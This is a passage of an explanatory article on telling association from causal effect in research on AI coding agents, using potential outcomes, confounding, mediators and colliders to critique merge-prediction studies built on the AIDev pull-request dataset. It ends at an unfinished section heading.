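# Association and causation in studies of AI tools: what observational data show and how trials and interviews can test it

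## Association, prediction and causal effect

Two quantities are associated when they vary together in a set of data, for whatever reason. A causal effect is the difference between what happens under one action and what would have happened to the same person or thing under another. Statisticians distinguish the two because either can occur without the other, and because practical advice usually requires knowing a causal effect, while most records show only associations. The distinction matters a great deal in research on artificial intelligence (AI) tools because people choose whether to use a tool and what to use it on, researchers then compare the results, and readers want to know whether to adopt the tool.

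A coding agent is a program built on an AI model that writes code, runs it, reads the result and continues without a person directing each step. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 researchers. Those who regularly used coding agents reported posting about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. The agents may cause this difference by taking over data analysis. But energetic researchers may simply be quicker to try new tools, and would have posted more papers anyway. Or researchers who already had several projects under way may have turned to agents because of their workload. Any of these could produce the same 75% difference, so the paper does not interpret it as a causal effect. The survey team is also running a randomised trial.

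In software development, a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. The project's maintainers review it and either merge it, making it part of the project, or close it. Researchers can collect these records in bulk and find which features are associated with merging, such as the length of the description or the agent that wrote the code. Advice like "write longer descriptions" also assumes that the same pull request would have been more likely to be merged with a longer description.

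### Describing, predicting and changing

An association is a pattern in existing records, and it is often enough to predict an outcome nobody has seen yet. A maintainer with two hundred open pull requests can use description length to guess which ones will be merged, even if length has no effect on merging and only marks careful contributors. Estimating a causal effect, meaning what would happen if we changed something, is different because the change can break the pattern that made the guess work. If every contributor starts padding descriptions, length no longer marks the careful ones.

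An association can be useful for prediction but dangerous as a basis for advice. In *Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán and Robins imagine that aspirin halves the risk of death over five years. Doctors prescribe it mainly to people at high risk, however, so aspirin takers die 1.5 times as often as other people. A life insurer could reasonably use that ratio to predict deaths, but a physician who withheld aspirin because of it would double her patients' risk.

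A cause can also affect an outcome without being associated with it in the data. In Cunningham's *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, a sailor turns the rudder to cancel each gust of wind, so the boat travels in a straight line. An onlooker who recorded the rudder's position and the boat's heading would find no relation between them and might conclude that the rudder was broken. Something similar could happen if developers gave coding agents only the hardest tasks. The agents might help a good deal, yet the finished work might look no better than work done without them.

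The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges such questions on a ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. Ordinary prediction, however accurate, belongs to seeing. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from software. The correlation between a program's complexity and its defect rate is an example of seeing. Whether enforced code review would reduce bugs is a question about doing, and whether a past project would have had fewer bugs under another testing framework is a question about imagining.

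### Potential outcomes

The standard definition of a causal effect goes back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. Units are the things under study, such as researchers, developers, individual tasks or pull requests. A treatment is an action or condition that each unit could have received or gone without, such as access to a coding agent. An outcome is something measured afterwards, such as the number of papers written in a year. Each unit has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome it would have with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome it would have without it. The causal effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0).

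We can observe only one of a researcher's two potential outcomes. If she spent the year with an agent, we observe Y(1) but not Y(0), the outcome she would have had without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His statistical solution was to estimate average effects instead of individual ones, using some units to learn about outcomes with the treatment and others to learn about outcomes without it. Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to an alternative, so "the effect of a coding agent" is undefined until someone specifies whether the alternative is an AI chatbot or no AI at all.

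The two most important averages are the average treatment effect, which is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over the whole population, and the effect on the treated, which is the same mean over only the units that got the treatment. They differ whenever the people who take up a tool gain more or less from it than the others would. Either average can also hide large differences between individuals. In Hernán and Robins's invented family of twenty, heart transplants have an average effect of zero, although they would kill six members who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die.

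All this assumes that every version of the treatment has the same effect and that treating one unit does not affect the outcomes of others. Either assumption can fail with AI tools. Two agents with the same brand name may differ in skill, and many agent-written pull requests can slow the review of everyone else's.

### What the observed gap contains

Suppose that researchers who use a coding agent write an average of 5 papers a year and those who don't use one write 3, an observed gap of 2 papers. Suppose also that the users would have written 4.5 papers without the agent, though no real study could record this. Then the agent raises their output by half a paper a year, and the other 1.5 papers of the gap would exist without it.

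The split holds in general, and the proof takes two steps. Write T = 1 for users and T = 0 for non-users, E for an average, and the vertical bar for "among". Users have the agent, so what the researcher observes for them is Y(1). For non-users it is Y(0). Therefore:

observed gap = E[Y(1) | T=1] − E[Y(0) | T=0]

Now subtract and add the same quantity, E[Y(0) | T=1], which is what users would have written without the agent:

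observed gap = (E[Y(1) | T=1] − E[Y(0) | T=1]) + (E[Y(0) | T=1] − E[Y(0) | T=0])

With the numbers above, 2 = (5 − 4.5) + (4.5 − 3) = 0.5 + 1.5. The first bracket is the effect on the users. The second is the difference that would exist between the groups if nobody had the tool, which Angrist and Pischke, in *The Experimental Ideal*, call selection bias. The equation is true by arithmetic, whatever the data. But researchers observe only the 5 and the 3. If the missing number were 3 instead of 4.5, the whole gap would be the effect. If it were 6, the agent would be reducing its users' output by one paper a year, and the published averages would be the same.

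The prior difference between the groups can even make a helpful treatment look harmful. Cunningham works through ten invented COVID patients whose doctor knows how long each would live with and without a ventilator, and ventilates only those it would help. The ventilated patients gain 4.4 years on average. They still live 0.4 years less than the others, because without ventilators they would have lived 4.8 years less (4.4 − 4.8 = −0.4). The comparison is misleading because the doctor chose the patients who would benefit. Developers who give an agent only the tasks that suit it are selecting in the same way, though in their case the comparison may well overstate the agent's benefit.

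A further discrepancy appears if the question concerns everybody and not only current users. Let one researcher in five be a user, and let the non-users gain just 0.2 papers if they took up the agent:

| Group | Share of researchers | Papers with the agent | Papers without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20% | 5 (observed) | 4.5 (never observed) | 0.5 |
| Non-users | 80% | 3.2 (never observed) | 3 (observed) | 0.2 |
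| Everybody | 100% | 3.56 | 3.3 | 0.26 |

The average effect over the whole population is 0.26 papers, about an eighth of the observed gap. The algebra in Causal Inference: The Mixtape's *Potential Outcomes Causal Model* divides the rest of the gap into two parts. The prior difference between users and non-users contributes 1.5 papers. The other 0.24 arises because users gain more than non-users would, and it equals the non-users' share of the population (0.8) times the difference between the two groups' effects (0.3).

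### Observing a treatment and setting it

A second notation, due to Pearl, marks the same distinction more briefly. P(Y | T) is the distribution of the outcome among units that happen to have a given treatment. P(Y | do(T)) is the distribution that would result if someone set the treatment to that value for every unit, regardless of what normally decides it. In the table, users of the agent (T = 1) average 5 papers and non-users (T = 0) average 3. Under do(T = 1), the average is 3.56 because it covers everyone, including the people who did not use the agent, and under do(T = 0) it is 3.3.

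Confounding is a difference between P(Y | T) and P(Y | do(T)) that comes from a common cause of treatment and outcome, called a confounder. Ambition would be a confounder if ambitious researchers both adopt agents early and write more papers with or without them. In the transplant family, 7 of the 13 treated members and 3 of the 7 untreated members die, although the operation makes no difference on average. We would expect this pattern when surgeons operate on the sickest patients. An analyst can also create a misleading gap by adjusting for a mediator (a variable through which the treatment works) or a collider (a variable that two other variables cause), but confounding is the first explanation to consider whenever people choose their own tools.

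Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues found a likely case of confounding in code generation. When they gave a set of programming problems to GPT-3, an early language model, longer and more elaborate prompts were associated with better code. But the length and complexity of the code snippets were also related to both the prompts and the quality of the output. After matching cases on those properties, the team found no statistically significant effect of the prompt. This doesn't show that the effect is zero, and matching can adjust only for measured confounders. Still, the result is enough to make the raw correlation a poor basis for advising people to write longer prompts.

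### Why random assignment helps and a larger sample does not

A larger sample reduces the error that comes from chance in who was sampled. A survey of fifty researchers might put the gap between users and non-users at 1.4 or 2.7 papers, while a survey of fifty thousand will put it very close to 2. But 2 is the wrong answer to the causal question, however precisely it is estimated, because it includes the prior difference of 1.5 papers. That difference exists in the population, so a larger sample does not reduce it.

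Angrist and Pischke illustrate the difference between association and causal effect with the 2005 round of a large American health survey, which asked people to rate their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 respondents who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not averaged 2.07. The difference is almost 59 times its standard error, too large to be due to chance. Yet few people would conclude that hospitals make people's health that much worse. Research on AI and scientific output has samples of similar size. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) followed 168,553 preprint authors. When critics challenged its method, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) defended the association in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, but expressly claimed no causal effect, because who adopts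 the technology, and when, is not random.

Random assignment is designed to remove the prior difference. If a coin flip decides who gets the agent, the assignment is unrelated to ambition, workload or anything else about the researchers, so both groups would, on average, have written the same number of papers without the agent. In symbols, E[Y(0) | T=1] = E[Y(0) | T=0], and the second bracket of the decomposition becomes zero. The same holds for Y(1), so both groups also stand to gain equally from the agent, on average. Hernán and Robins call such groups exchangeable because treating the other group instead would have given the same expected result. The rest of the observed gap is the average effect.

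In the example, a trial that randomised the whole population would find about 3.56 papers in one group and 3.3 in the other, a gap of 0.26. To measure the 0.5-paper gain among current users, the experimenters would have to randomise only those users, which means taking the agent away from some of them.

In Cunningham's simulation of 100,000 patients, the true average effect of a ventilator is 0.59 years of life. When the all-knowing doctor chooses who gets one, the observed gap between patients with and without ventilators is 0.24 years. When an indifferent doctor ventilates the first 50,000 patients to arrive and nobody else, the gap is 0.56 years. This is close to the true effect, even without random assignment, because order of arrival had nothing to do with who would benefit.

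Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, but not in every draw. If ten patients are split at random into two groups of five, there is a 1 in 252 chance of getting exactly the groups that the all-knowing doctor chose, which would make ventilators appear to shorten life. A larger sample does help here, because only chance makes the groups differ at the start. The argument also assumes that people stick to their assigned treatment and that the experimenters learn everyone's outcome. If a developer assigned to work without an agent uses one anyway, the difference between the groups no longer measures the effect of using it.

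## What models that predict outcomes from features measure

Studies of coding agents rarely assign anything at random. More often, researchers download thousands of pull requests, fit a model that predicts which ones maintainers merge, and rank the features by how much they contributed to the predictions. Even if the model is very accurate, it and the ranking describe only associations, so improving a highly ranked feature may not make a pull request more likely to be merged.

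### The AIDev dataset

Many of these studies use AIDev, a public collection of agentic pull requests (those written by a coding agent) from the code-hosting site GitHub. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). It also includes comments, reviews and code changes for a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks). According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev identifies agents' work by bot accounts, automatic labels and the data attached to each commit (a saved step of work). It misses changes that developers generate with an agent but submit without any of these marks.

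OpenAI Codex wrote 21,799 of the curated pull requests and Claude Code only 459, so a result for "agents" in general is mostly a result for Codex. The collection also stops on 1 August 2025, though *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) still sampled from it in October 2026. That paper also cites evidence that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopted these agents. Patterns in how people reviewed the agents of early 2025 may not hold for current ones.

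### Building a model of merging

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) built a typical model of this kind in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*. They combined the curated agentic pull requests with 6,618 written by people, for a total of 40,214. From each record they extracted 64 features in six families: the size of the change and its commits, the description, the submitter, the repository, linked issues, and the reviews and discussion. They labelled a pull request as merged if GitHub had recorded a merge time and as unmerged otherwise, so pull requests that were still open counted as failures.

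They then fitted logistic regressions: one for people's pull requests, one for all the agentic ones, and one for each agent. A logistic regression works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A pull request with an 80% chance of merging has odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If p is the predicted probability of merging and x₁, x₂ and so on are the features, the model is:

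log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The fitting procedure finds the weights b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Raising the constant e to the power b₁ gives the odds ratio for x₁, the factor by which the predicted odds differ between two pull requests that are one unit apart on x₁ and identical on every other feature in the model. With an odds ratio of 2, if the pull request with the lower x₁ has a predicted chance of 50%, the other has 67%. If the first has 90%, the other has only 95%. The odds ratio compares different pull requests as they were recorded, not the same pull request before and after a change.

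Some teams instead use a tree ensemble, such as a random forest. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions ("more than three files changed?"), and a random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Trees can capture patterns that a weighted sum misses, but they have no coefficients, so analysts use feature importance, a score for how much the model's predictions rely on each feature.

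To estimate how the model would do on new cases, Yoshioka and colleagues divided the data into five parts, fitted the model on four, predicted the fifth, and repeated this for each part. One of their measures was AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen merged pull request above a randomly chosen unmerged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their models reached 0.960 for agentic pull requests and 0.878 for people's. Another measure, F1, combines precision (the share of predicted merges that really happened) with recall (the share of real merges that the model predicted):

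F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The agentic model's F1 was 0.923.

Finally, the team ranked the families of features by removing one at a time and measuring how much worse the model fitted. Submitter features accounted for 76% of the agentic model's explanatory power and 69% of the other model's, while reviews and discussion accounted for 5% and 7%. One submitter feature was whether the submitter was also the integrator, the person who decides on the pull request. When this was true, the odds of merging were about 219 times as high for people's pull requests and about 5,419 times as high for agentic ones. An odds ratio of 5,419 turns a 10% chance into 99.8%. These ratios don't estimate the effect of self-merging, because people who merge their own work have already decided to accept it. Each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for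 people's pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agentic ones, though difficult changes may attract more comments.

### Baselines and timing

A high score means little without a baseline. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, also used AIDev, but limited their models to what a maintainer could know at the moment of submission, such as the length of the title and description, the popularity of the repository, and the size of the change. They excluded comments, test results and later commits. Their abstract reports F1 scores above 0.95. However, maintainers had merged about 92% of the pull requests, so a rule that always guesses "merged" does almost as well:

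| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.998 | 0.958 | 0.676 |
| Always "merged" | 0.918 | 0.918 | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.500 |
| Logistic regression | 0.772 | 0.936 | 0.807 | 0.866 | 0.617 |

About 82 of every 1,000 pull requests end up unmerged. The precision and recall in the table imply that the random forest correctly flags only three or four of those 82 and wrongly flags about two that maintainers merge. The logistic regression correctly flags about 31 but wrongly flags about 177. A maintainer who wants warning of likely rejections might prefer the logistic regression, although its F1 is much lower.

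AUC is more informative here because a model can't raise it by always predicting the more common outcome. The random forest's AUC was 0.676, modestly better than the 0.500 expected by chance. It fell to 0.609 with equal numbers of human and agentic pull requests. Review effort was harder to predict. The features accounted for 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. Predictions of time to merge were off by an average of 24 hours.

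Timing probably explains much of why Yoshioka and colleagues got 0.960, although the two teams used different labels, samples and models, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The identity of the integrator and the number of comments are unknown when a pull request arrives. A forecast can use only features that are known when it is made, a requirement that Shmueli (2010) calls ex-ante availability in *To Explain or to Predict?*. For example, the barrel can help to explain a wine's quality afterwards, but it can't be used to forecast that quality while the grapes are on the vine. In an earlier study of pull requests by Dey and Mockus, cited by Pansuriya and colleagues, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.77 without the features that change after submission. Pooling also hides differences between tools, as the separate models by Yoshioka and colleagues ranged from 0.775 for GitHub Copilot to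 0.997 for Codex.

### From accurate predictions to "what matters"

Yoshioka and colleagues describe their models as strong, "suggesting that the observations derived from these models are meaningful". The argument is that the models predict well, so their coefficients must be right, and so the coefficients show what matters for merging. As we have seen, whether a model "predicts well" depends on the baseline and on when the features become available. The other two steps fail even if a model predicts very well.

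Accurate predictions do not establish that the coefficients are right, because different coefficients can give identical predictions. Suppose a model uses both the number of words in a description and the number of characters, and every description in the data averages five characters per word. Here are three invented models, with the amount that each adds to the log-odds of merging:

| Model | Weight per word | Weight per character | 100 words, 500 characters | 100 words, 600 characters |
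|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.002 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.005 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The three models make the same prediction for every pull request in the data, so they have the same AUC and F1, and a million more records of the same kind would not distinguish them. Yet the word count has all the importance in A and none in B. The models' predictions differ only when someone breaks the pattern, for example by using longer words, as in the last column, and advice is about changes of this kind.

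Removing features one at a time does not solve the problem. If an analyst drops either the word count or the character count and refits the model, the other makes up for it completely, so each looks worthless even if the two together carry a lot of information. Real features are seldom exact multiples of each other, but when they are close, chance variation in the sample can determine which one appears to matter. Yoshioka and colleagues removed ten of their 106 model terms because they overlapped too much with others, and only four terms remained from the family of eight description features. This makes the estimates more stable, but the estimate for a remaining term may also reflect the terms that were removed.

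SHAP values, a popular way to explain the predictions of complex models, have a similar limitation because they describe one model's output for one case. The method uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among cooperating players, treating the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. Suppose the average predicted chance of merging is 80% and the model gives one pull request 95%. SHAP might attribute 10 of the extra 15 percentage points to its long description and 5 to its repository. Each share is the average change in the prediction when that feature's value is added, across all possible orders of adding the features. The shares always sum to the gap between this prediction and the average one. In the standard calculation for a linear model, SHAP would assign all the credit for description length to the word count in model A, none in model B and half in model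 C.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that Shapley values have mathematical problems as a measure of importance, and that the remedies bring further complications, including a need for causal reasoning. The documentation of the SHAP software includes *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* (Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues), which warns against assuming that tools like SHAP identify what decision makers should manipulate.

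In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) used overlapping features to predict which agentic pull requests would fall in the most demanding fifth, judged by the number of reviews and comments. The AUC was 0.957 with all the features available at submission and 0.933 with the size of the change alone. On repositories not used for fitting, these fell to about 0.83 and 0.65, so how much the other features add depends heavily on where the test cases come from. The features ranked highest by SHAP were lines added, description length and total changes, although total changes normally include lines added.

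A wrong model can even predict better than the true one. Shmueli shows this by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected error = irreducible noise + bias² + variance of the estimate

Prediction error includes bias, which comes from misspecifying the model, and variance, which comes from estimating it with a limited sample. Suppose that leaving out a real but weak cause adds 0.01 in squared bias, while estimating its coefficient from a small sample would add 0.03 in variance. A forecaster should leave it out because that adds less error. But anyone who read the model as a list of causes would wrongly conclude that the omitted cause has no effect.

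Poor prediction also doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Suppose maintainers flip a coin to decide which contributors must use a description template, and the template raises the merge rate from 50% to 55%. A model with the template as its only feature would have an AUC of about 0.525, hardly better than guessing. The effect would still be real, and the maintainers could estimate it precisely in a large enough trial.

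Even if the coefficients describe the population exactly, they are still associations, and no safer as a basis for advice than the insurer's ratio in the aspirin example.

### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions don't require knowing a causal effect. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought with another who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Both care about rain, but only the first needs to know whether the dance causes it.

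A little calculus makes the difference exact. Let a be the action, Y the outcome, and π(a, Y) the payoff. Changing the action changes the payoff in two ways:

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (dY/da)

The term ∂π/∂a is the direct value of the action, given the outcome Y. An umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so deciding whether to take one requires a forecast of Y, in this case whether it will rain. The remaining term includes dY/da, the effect of the action on the outcome, which is zero for the umbrella because carrying one doesn't change the weather. A rain dance is useful only if it brings rain, so its value depends entirely on dY/da.

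Planning next month's reviewing is close to the umbrella case. If a model forecasts many demanding pull requests, a project can find more reviewers, whether or not the model's features cause the extra work. Triage, the sorting of incoming work by urgency or expected effort, is often similar. Dao and colleagues found that the fifth of pull requests with the highest predicted effort contained 69% of the most demanding ones. A maintainer could send that fifth to experienced reviewers. Pansuriya and colleagues recommend using their models as advisory tools rather than for automatic decisions, which is sensible because the models explained little of the variation in effort.

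The umbrella comparison does not apply when acting on the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose maintainers stop reading pull requests that a model scores as unlikely to merge. Those pull requests will then go unmerged, and the model will look accurate even if many of them were good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that this can happen in a simple medical setting where predictions guide treatment decisions. Monitoring accuracy would not reveal the harm. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) treats introducing a predictive system as a policy change, to be compared with how people would have decided without it.

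Prediction also has scientific uses. Shmueli points out that it can suggest new hypotheses, and that it sets a benchmark: if a theory predicts far worse than a model with no theory behind it, there is probably something left to discover. The ranking by Yoshioka and colleagues is useful for suggesting hypotheses because it raises the question of who merges agents' work, which would not have come up in a study of code quality alone.

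### Disclaimers followed by advice

Yoshioka and colleagues say that their models "identify correlations, not causal relationships". They also draw three practical implications, which don't all need the same evidence. Their proposal that projects require a third party to approve agents' work doesn't depend on a causal estimate. The submitter was also the integrator in 77.5% of merged agentic pull requests, compared with 57.6% of people's, and that is reason enough for a project that values independent review to look into the matter. The team also encourages maintainers to give agents smaller tasks, so that the results are easier to review and integrate, and suggests choosing agents to suit a project's workflow. These two suggestions need causal evidence, because the first assumes that smaller tasks would make the same work easier to merge, and the second that another agent would have done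 better on it.

Dao and colleagues likewise call their claims "correlational rather than causal". Yet in the same paragraph they refer to the "protective effect" of a stated plan, and they then recommend that maintainers quickly reject complex pull requests without one. For this filter to work, a stated plan might only need to predict outcomes. But their detector looked for keywords such as "plan:" or "steps:", and once the rule became known, contributors could tell their agents to add those words. Whether adding them would reduce anybody's reviewing work is a causal question. Li and colleagues also move from association to advice in the research agenda they propose for AIDev. They ask which practices "correlate with the quality" of agentic pull requests, and then how those practices can inform concrete guidelines for developers.

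The habit is much older in medicine. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, examined 1,170 non-randomised studies from 18 prominent journals. "Associate" was the main linking word in 45.7% of the abstracts. About a third of the abstracts recommended some action, and in 44.5% of those the recommendation implied a stronger causal claim than the sentence reporting the finding. The ratings were subjective and the raters often disagreed, including about "associate", which 26 of the 47 who rated individual words thought carried at least some causal meaning. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, the medical journal JAMA allows causal language only for randomised trials, yet researchers still discuss "risk factors" in observational studies as targets for intervention.

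The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued in 2018 that researchers should stop using "association" as a euphemism. He accepts that an observational study cannot prove causation, but says that many such studies have a causal aim and that hiding it harms the work. An analyst who wants to know whether a daily glass of wine changes the risk of heart disease has to ask what else differs between drinkers and non-drinkers. An analyst who only wants to predict who will develop heart disease can use those differences as more information for the forecast. Readers can't judge whether a paper's analysis suits its question unless they know which question that is. Hernán would therefore use causal language for the aim, the methods and the discussion of how far the evidence supports a causal reading, but not for the results, where he would report the numbers without interpreting them.

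There are also serious arguments for cautious wording. Good trials have contradicted many causal claims from observational health research. "Associated with" is accurate whether or not the suspected mechanism exists, and it might make readers more sceptical of the advice that follows.

Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, asked 142 people, mostly academic psychologists, to rate summaries of invented non-experimental studies. Some summaries used causal language and others used ambiguous terms such as "predicts". Readers rated the ambiguously worded studies as better designed and analysed, by 0.34 to 0.80 standard deviations, and as supporting the policy recommendations at least as well. The evidence is limited because the participants came through social media and a mailing list, and only 63 correctly answered that one of their two summaries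 used explicitly causal language. Still, 53 thought that both did, which suggests that many readers infer a causal claim even from ambiguous wording.

On this evidence, Hernán's argument is stronger for any study that ends in advice. A study that only forecasts workload can use the language of prediction throughout. But if Dao and colleagues want maintainers to insist on plans, they are asking whether requiring a plan would reduce the reviewing that the same pull request needs. If they stated that question openly, they would have to explain why pull requests with plans might get less reviewing even if the plans had no effect.

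## Why an association can differ from the effect

Pull requests with plans might get less review because careful developers are more likely to ask for plans, or because simple tasks are easier to plan. Researchers distinguish such explanations with causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Plans and review could vary together because plans affect review, but also because of other paths through the diagram (such as task simplicity affecting both), the choice of which cases to study, or mistakes in recording the outcome.

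### Confounding by the mix of tasks

Consider a diagram in which the agent has no effect on merging at all:

agent used ← type of task → merging

The choice of agent and merging are still associated. The type of task is a confounder because it affects both which agent a developer picks and how likely the maintainers are to merge the result.

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, studied 7,156 pull requests by five agents in AIDev. Maintainers merged 82.1% of the documentation changes and 66.1% of the new features. Imagine two equally good agents that both have exactly these merge rates. Developers give the first agent 80% documentation and 20% features, and give the second the reverse:

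first agent: 0.8 × 82.1 + 0.2 × 66.1 = 78.9%

second agent: 0.2 × 82.1 + 0.8 × 66.1 = 69.3%

The first agent's overall merge rate is 9.6 percentage points higher, although switching agents would not change the merge rate for either kind of work. The gap equals the difference between the agents' shares of documentation work (0.6) times the difference in merge rates between the two kinds of work (16 points).

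The real task mixes were less lopsided. Documentation made up 8.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests and 16.9% of Cursor's, while new features made up 28.9% of Codex's and 52.5% of Claude Code's. Pinna and colleagues therefore compared the agents within each type of task. Codex had an overall merge rate of 77.9%, compared with 61.6% for Devin, and the gap was wider for bug fixes, at 83.0% against 45.6%. Applying the average merge rate for each type of task to the two agents' mixes shows that the mixes can account for no more than about 6 of the 16 points between them overall. So the task mix, at least as these broad labels measure it, is not the main reason Codex had a higher merge rate than Devin.

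The repository may matter more. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, Russo (2026) estimated that differences between repositories account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agentic pull requests stay open, after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that repositories that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agentic pull requests accepted 33% of agents' fixes for slow code, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. If Codex's users tend to work in repositories that accept most agentic pull requests, Codex will look better than it is. Comparing agents within the same repository would help check for this, but Russo found that only 8.3% of AIDev's curated repositories had received pull requests from two or more of the five agents.

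Confounding can also hide an effect. Devin's merge rate rose by about 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, while the share of new features in its work grew by 9.8 points. Pinna and colleagues suggest that Devin may have improved more than the rise shows, because its tasks became harder. That is plausible, but developers who adopted Devin later may also have worked in projects that accept contributions more readily.

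### Variables recorded after the treatment

Comparing agents within a type of task is a simple form of adjustment, and it helps because the task usually exists before anyone picks an agent. Models of whether a pull request gets merged include many features that arise after the agent is picked, such as the number of reviewer comments, the number of commits and who merged the change. Adjusting for these can remove part of the agent's effect or create an association that wasn't there.

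The result of a project's automated checks can be a mediator:

agent used → automated checks pass → merging

Adjusting for a variable through which a treatment works can hide the treatment's effect. Suppose two agents differ only in how often their code passes a project's automated checks, which is 90% of the time for one and 60% for the other. Maintainers merge 80% of the pull requests that pass and 20% of those that fail, so the better agent has a merge rate of 74% and its rival 56%, an effect of 18 points. But the two agents have equal merge rates among pull requests that passed, and also among those that failed, so an analyst who adjusted for the checks would conclude that the choice of agent makes no difference. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, call such a variable a bad control for anyone who wants the whole effect.

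The number of commits is partly a mediator, since agents often add commits when reviewers ask for changes. In Yoshioka and colleagues' models for each agent, one more commit was associated with 2.11 times the odds of merging for Copilot, 1.57 times for Codex, and about 7% lower odds for Devin. Telling Copilot's users to make more commits would be a mistake, because they could split the same change into ten commits without giving a maintainer any new reason to merge it.

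Reviewer comments raise a second problem, because the agent is not their only cause:

agent used → reviewer comments ← difficulty of the task → merging

Comments are a collider in this example because both the agent and the task's difficulty affect them. Suppose a project assigns 400 tasks to two agents by coin flip, and each happens to get 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Maintainers merge 90% of the easy changes and 50% of the hard ones, whichever agent wrote them. Reviewers comment on every hard change. They also comment on half of agent A's easy changes, because A's formatting is untidy, but on none of agent B's easy changes.

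| Pull requests | Agent A merged | Agent B merged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 140 of 200 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| With comments | 95 of 150 (63%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Without comments | 45 of 50 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

Agents A and B are equally likely to get their work merged, but among pull requests with comments, the merge rate is 13 points lower for B, the tidier agent. B gets comments only when the task is hard, whereas A may also get them just for formatting. Comparing pull requests with the same number of comments therefore compares tasks of different difficulty.

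Random assignment does not prevent the bias that can come from adjusting for, or selecting on, something the treatment could have changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, describe a trial of whether a civics class makes students more likely to vote. If the class raises interest in politics, the students who are still uninterested afterwards are the hardest to interest. Comparing them with uninterested students who never took the class could make the class appear to reduce voting. The bias can be of any size and in either direction. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 46.7% had adjusted or selected in this way.

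The order of events is a good first test of whether to adjust for a variable, but Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for some later variables is harmless and adjusting for some earlier ones creates bias. Suppose a project has a file of instructions for coding agents. The maintainers may have written it because they are enthusiastic about AI, which also affects which agent they use, or because the code is hard to work with, which also affects merging. Among projects with such a file, the less enthusiastic maintainers will tend to have more difficult code. An analyst who compared only these projects would therefore find a link between the choice of agent and the difficulty of the code, even if the two were unrelated among projects in general.

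### Who merged the pull request

The largest coefficient in the study by Yoshioka and colleagues, an odds ratio of 5,419, is for a feature recorded at the same moment as the outcome. The feature is 1 if the submitter was also the integrator. The team counted open pull requests as unmerged, and because these have no integrator, the feature can't be 1 for them. A value of 1 therefore rules out, by definition, being unmerged because the pull request is still open. For closed pull requests, the feature mostly records a decision the submitter had already made.

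The feature is also a proxy for other things. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (2021), which predates coding agents, likewise found that this feature had the most influence on decisions, and notes that core members of a project can merge their own pull requests. Core membership may then be a common cause, giving people both the right to merge their own changes and the knowledge to write changes worth merging.

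The type of account an agent uses also matters. Russo notes that Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, while a pull request by Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the name of the developer who started the agent. A developer who launches Codex and merges its work is therefore recorded as both submitter and integrator. If the developer uses Copilot instead, the records show two different accounts. This may explain why the separate models by Yoshioka and colleagues had AUCs of 0.997, 0.969 and 0.904 for the three agents that use developers' accounts, compared with 0.775 for Copilot and 0.810 for Devin.

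Leaving the feature in the model can also distort the other coefficients. Cinelli and colleagues explain that adjusting for an effect of the outcome generally biases the estimate of a treatment's effect, except when the true effect is zero.

### Work that never enters the data

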